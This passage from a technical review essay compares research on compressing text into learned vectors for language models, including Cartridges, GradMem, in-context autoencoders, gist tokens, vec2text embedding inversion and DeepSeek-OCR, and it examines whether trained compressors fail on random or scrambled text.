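In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) show that the training objective strongly affects how well a model can use what the vectors hold. They kept a language model frozen and trained vectors that its attention heads could read in every layer. When they trained the vectors only to predict a long document, the model memorised it almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions about it badly. They then had the model write questions and answers about the document, and trained the vectors so that its predictions matched those it made with the document in view. On average across their benchmarks, the model then performed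 as well as it did when reading the full document, using 38.6 times less memory.

So a frozen model can use learned vectors flexibly if they are trained for that. However, these vectors contain far more numbers than a single memory vector, so the result doesn't show that one input vector could do the same. Accuracy also depended on the vectors' starting values. On questions about medical records, it was 29.9% when the vectors started as random numbers and 55.3% when they started as the model's own internal vectors for the start of the document. The reconstruction searches usually start from random numbers. *Cartridges++* (2026) adds general instructions to the training data to keep the vectors from disrupting the model's responses to unrelated requests, a problem similar to the interference on HellaSwag.

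The reconstruction loss can also produce usable vectors if the model learns to work with them. In *GradMem*, Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) trained a model and a set of starting vectors so that a few rounds of search on a text would store what the model needed to answer questions about it. The search minimized only the reconstruction loss, with the model's weights fixed. On single sentences from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, GPT-2 answered 54.9% of questions correctly from the vectors and 64.2% when given the sentence itself. The vectors provided little compression, as there were 32 of them for about 40 tokens.

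This preparatory training was essential. In a simpler task, the model correctly looked up one of eight stored pairs of symbols 99.7% of the time after one round of search. Accuracy fell to 12.9% when the training no longer took full account of how the search would change the vectors. Ordinary pretrained models, like those Tarasov and colleagues tested, have had no such training, so their failure to use a memory vector is weak evidence of how much of their language ability they use to decode one.

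## Do trained text compressors also fail on random text?

Most of them do much worse on random text than on ordinary prose, and some fail almost completely. But they have a component that the reconstruction experiments lack. An encoder, a network trained on many texts, reads each new text and computes vectors for it, with no search. The two methods solve different problems:

$$\text{Search:}\quad v = \arg\min_{v'} \mathcal{L}(v'; x)$$

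$$\text{Encoder:}\quad v = f_\theta(x), \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{training texts}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta'}(y); y)\right]$$

A search adjusts the vectors to minimize the reconstruction loss on one text, whereas training an encoder adjusts its weights to minimize the average loss over the training texts. If those texts are all books and web pages, training doesn't reward the encoder for handling random words too. The encoder may therefore compute bad vectors for a random text even if good ones exist.

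Encoders are much faster than a search, but they usually compress less. One encoder described below compresses eight 512-token passages in 0.6 seconds, while a search can take minutes for one text. Tarasov and colleagues put the typical limit for lossless compression with an encoder at about 10 tokens per vector, compared with about 1,500 for a search.

Like Mezentsev and Oseledets, Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that a separate network could learn to predict proto-tokens. *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion, describes a similar attempt with memory vectors. The researchers trained a small network to output the vector that a search had found for each text, but it could only memorise a small set of examples. These vectors are hard to predict because many vectors work for each text, and the search picks among them more or less arbitrarily. An encoder trained on the reconstruction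 loss doesn't have to match a particular vector and can output any that works.

### The shifted-text control

In *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) built such an encoder from Llama-7b, an early Llama model, by adding about 1% more weights and training only those. The encoder turns up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors, and the original frozen model reconstructs the text from them token by token.

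They tested it on three kinds of 512-token text. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. This conversion assumes the loss is a per-token average in natural logarithms.

| Text | Loss | BLEU | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99.3 | 1 |
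| Token numbers shifted by one | 1.63 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 | 95 |

Ge and colleagues made the shifted text by adding 1 to every token's vocabulary number. If "the cat saw the dog" has the numbers 5, 9, 7, 5, 2, the shifted version has 6, 10, 8, 6, 3. The first and fourth tokens still match, but they are no longer "the". Like a simple substitution cipher, the shift preserves repeated tokens, repeated pairs and the number of different tokens, but the result is gibberish.

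The shift therefore controls for regularities within the passage. A compressor that used only those regularities would do equally well on normal and shifted text, and this encoder clearly doesn't. The regularities still seem to help, since the loss is much lower on shifted text than on random text.

However, this control can't separate grammar from simpler patterns learned in training. The shift changes which tokens and token pairs are common, so an encoder that had learned only the token frequencies and word pairs of English would also do badly. Shuffled prose, one of the controls missing from the reconstruction experiments, would be more informative here too.

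BLEU also makes the failure on random text look more complete than it is. If the random text was drawn uniformly from Llama-7b's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the vectors narrowed the candidates for each token from 32,000 to the equivalent of 95. That takes about 8.4 bits per token, or 4,300 bits for the passage. For normal text, Llama-7b's surprisal is only about 3.3 bits per token, so the vectors need to supply only about 1,700 bits for perfect reconstruction. The encoder may therefore have passed on more information about the random text than about the normal text, though not enough to reproduce it.

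Ge and colleagues don't explain how they drew the random tokens. If they used natural token frequencies, the random text would contain an amount of information closer to that of normal text. Either way, a test at a single length can't show whether the encoder is unable to handle random text or the passage exceeded its capacity. Normal passages of about 500 tokens were already near the limit, with exact reconstruction typically breaking down about 60% of the way through. Testing shorter random passages would have shown whether the encoder can handle random text at any length.

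On normal text, the model mistakenly restored "large pretrained language models" as "large pretrained models", and "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves". Ge and colleagues compare this to human memory. If the vectors simply listed the tokens, such errors would be unlikely, which suggests that the vectors and the model's own predictions both affect the wording. However, these are only a few examples from one passage.

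### Surprising details in ordinary text

In a related method, a model learns to condense its input into a few extra tokens, called gist tokens, and then works from those. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) reports failures when the model had to copy exact phrases. For example, when asked to choose a category from a list, it answered "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture".

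Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, tested whether surprising content is more likely to get lost. They took documents about a particular subject and inserted a sentence giving that subject's "special" food or eight-digit number. In half the conditions, they replaced the subject's name with "Mr. Tree", who was unrelated to the document. The table shows how well a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B recalled the food or number.

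| Tokens per gist token | Food, document's subject | Food, Mr. Tree | Number, document's subject | Number, Mr. Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| 8 | 50.7 | 35.8 | 69.2 | 59.0 |
| 16 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 20.9 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 |

Relevance makes no difference when the gist tokens have plenty of room, and matters most at 8 tokens per gist token. But a random number is equally unpredictable whoever it belongs to, and at that ratio the model recalled numbers better than foods. The experiment therefore shows that content is harder to recall when it doesn't fit the topic, not when it is random.

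In another test, the model had to recall a random 32-digit identifier. Its accuracy on the whole string was less than half its accuracy on the first four digits, while the uncompressed model showed no such drop. One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy would fall by about half even if the model got each of the other 28 digits right 97.5% of the time.

Gist tokens are also poor at storing exact wording in general. Deng and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter decoder to recover book text from gist tokens. It got 77% of tokens right when each gist token replaced 4 text tokens, and 10% when each replaced 32. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) reports failures even with one gist token per text token, when nothing needs compressing. Training is part of the problem, because adding a reconstruction loss raised Deng and colleagues'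 score on a group of exact-recall tasks from 40.6 to 62.0 at the lowest compression ratio.

Errors that make a text more plausible are a more direct sign of language knowledge. *When Less is More* (2026) describes 27 trained compressors, built from nine models at three compression ratios. Some replaced "the white strawberry" with "the red strawberry". To measure this tendency, the researchers compressed passages with deliberately false statements, such as that Einstein was born in France, and asked questions about the altered facts.

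With 4 tokens per vector, a compressor based on a 90-billion-parameter Llama model preserved 71% of the altered facts, while a 3-billion-parameter one preserved 83%. But the larger compressor had a higher BLEU score, 0.97 versus 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that larger models more often overwrite the source with what they learned in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger compressor also did worse on questions about who did what to whom, which mostly didn't involve false facts. It seems to lose details more generally.

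### Passwords and code from sentence embeddings

Vec2text tries to recover text from sentence embeddings, although the encoders that produce them are trained to represent meaning, not to allow reconstruction. A trained network generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the target embedding and revises the candidate. The method is therefore partway between an encoder-based system and a search run separately for each text, although it searches over texts instead of vectors.

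Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the method in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and tested it on 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three difficulty levels. One version recovered 36% of the easy passwords exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The other version recovered no passwords, but it recovered 94% of 32-token passages of ordinary text.

So recovery doesn't always require a meaningful sentence, though many of the passwords do have some meaning, including "mafia4" and "sandy13" among the easy ones and "Nijiclanevolutionteam4" among the hard ones. The hard passwords are also longer, averaging 11.2 tokens compared with 3.5 for the easy ones, so the effects of difficulty and length can't be separated. Both versions work best on texts as long as those they trained on, 32 and 128 tokens, which puts all the passwords at a disadvantage. Ordinary phrases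 of the same lengths would have been a useful comparison.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) controlled for length by using only texts of 60 to 80 characters. They trained vec2text on web passages for three embedding models and tested it on 800 texts of each kind. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, vec2text exactly recovered 47% of instructions about health and 25% of general instructions. Code snippets had the lowest recovery rate for every model. Code scored 47 to 68 out of 100 for similarity to the original, while all kinds of prose scored above 87.

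Code is neither random nor meaningless, so its low scores suggest that text only has to be unfamiliar to the trained network to score poorly. Elaasar and Lopes point out that the high score for health questions may come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". They didn't test random strings.

### Reading scrambled pages

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) compresses text by turning it into an image. A vision encoder converts the image of a page into a small number of vectors, called vision tokens, and a language model writes out the text from them. The system can recover more than ten times as many text tokens as it has vision tokens. *RTPrune* (2026) lists 64 vision tokens for DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny mode, 100 for Small and 256 for Base.

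Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much of this depends on the language model. They made images of 112 English pages and of several altered versions. In one, they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In another, they shuffled the letters in 10% of words. A third consisted entirely of strings of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed case. The table shows the percentage of text that DeepSeek-OCR read correctly.

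| Text | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd substitutions | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The language model clearly influences the output. It turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr" into "expected", although the image showed the scrambled letters. The absurd substitutions barely affect performance in Base mode but lower it by 11 percentage points in Tiny mode, so the system depends more on plausible wording when it has fewer vision tokens.

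Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". That goes too far, since a language model couldn't guess 88% of a page without a lot of information from the image. Random letters are also much harder to compress. Each one carries 5.7 bits if all 52 upper- and lower-case letters are equally likely, whereas a good language model can encode English in roughly 1 bit per letter. Even a system that used its 64 vision tokens optimally would therefore read less of a random page than of an English one. Mixed case also makes the letters harder to recognize visually, because pairs such as "s" and "S" differ mainly in size.

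The random pages are legible, however. PaddleOCR-v5, which recognises characters separately from any language processing, read 94.4% of the original text and 89.5% of the random letters. It isn't a fair comparison for Tiny mode, because it doesn't have to compress a page into 64 vectors. The other systems that, like DeepSeek-OCR, go directly from image to text scored between 38% and 80% on random letters, so dependence on language varies a lot even within this type of system.

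In *Context Cascade Compression*, Liu and Qiu (2025) left out the image and trained one language model to compress text into vectors and another to restore it. With 32 vectors, their system restored 93% of the text on English pages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens. They also give two examples of disordered text, one English and one Chinese, which the system reproduced word for word.

The English example seems to be ordinary sentences with the words in reverse order, including "smile a with walked". It shows that a trained compressor can sometimes reconstruct text without normal grammar. But the passage is only 209 tokens long, so the system had far more room per token than it did for the full pages, and the words still share a topic. Two successes without scores don't show how much the disorder reduces capacity.

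### What carries over to optimised vectors

Kuratov and colleagues needed only one optimised vector to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 792 tokens of random words. Ge and colleagues used 128 vectors for 512 random tokens, with an older Llama model as the frozen decoder. Random tokens are harder to reproduce than random words, but 128 vectors very probably have enough capacity for them. The compressor probably failed because its encoder never learned to use that capacity for random text.

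Researchers could check this by optimising the encoder's vectors for a random passage by gradient descent, with both networks frozen. If the decoder then reproduced the passage, the encoder would have caused the original failure. If it still failed after a thorough search, the frozen decoder would be the more likely limit, and the result would also be evidence about optimised vectors.

So far, the failures on random text show only that trained compressors depend on regularities they have learned, which may not be true of optimised vectors. In DeepSeek-OCR, vec2text and Liu and Qiu's system, the network that writes the text was also trained for the task, so it may decode vectors differently from an ordinary frozen model.

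The plausible errors, at least those made by Ge and colleagues' frozen decoder, apply slightly better to token-by-token reconstruction. All the compressors described here generate text token by token, so they provide no direct evidence about one-pass reconstruction.
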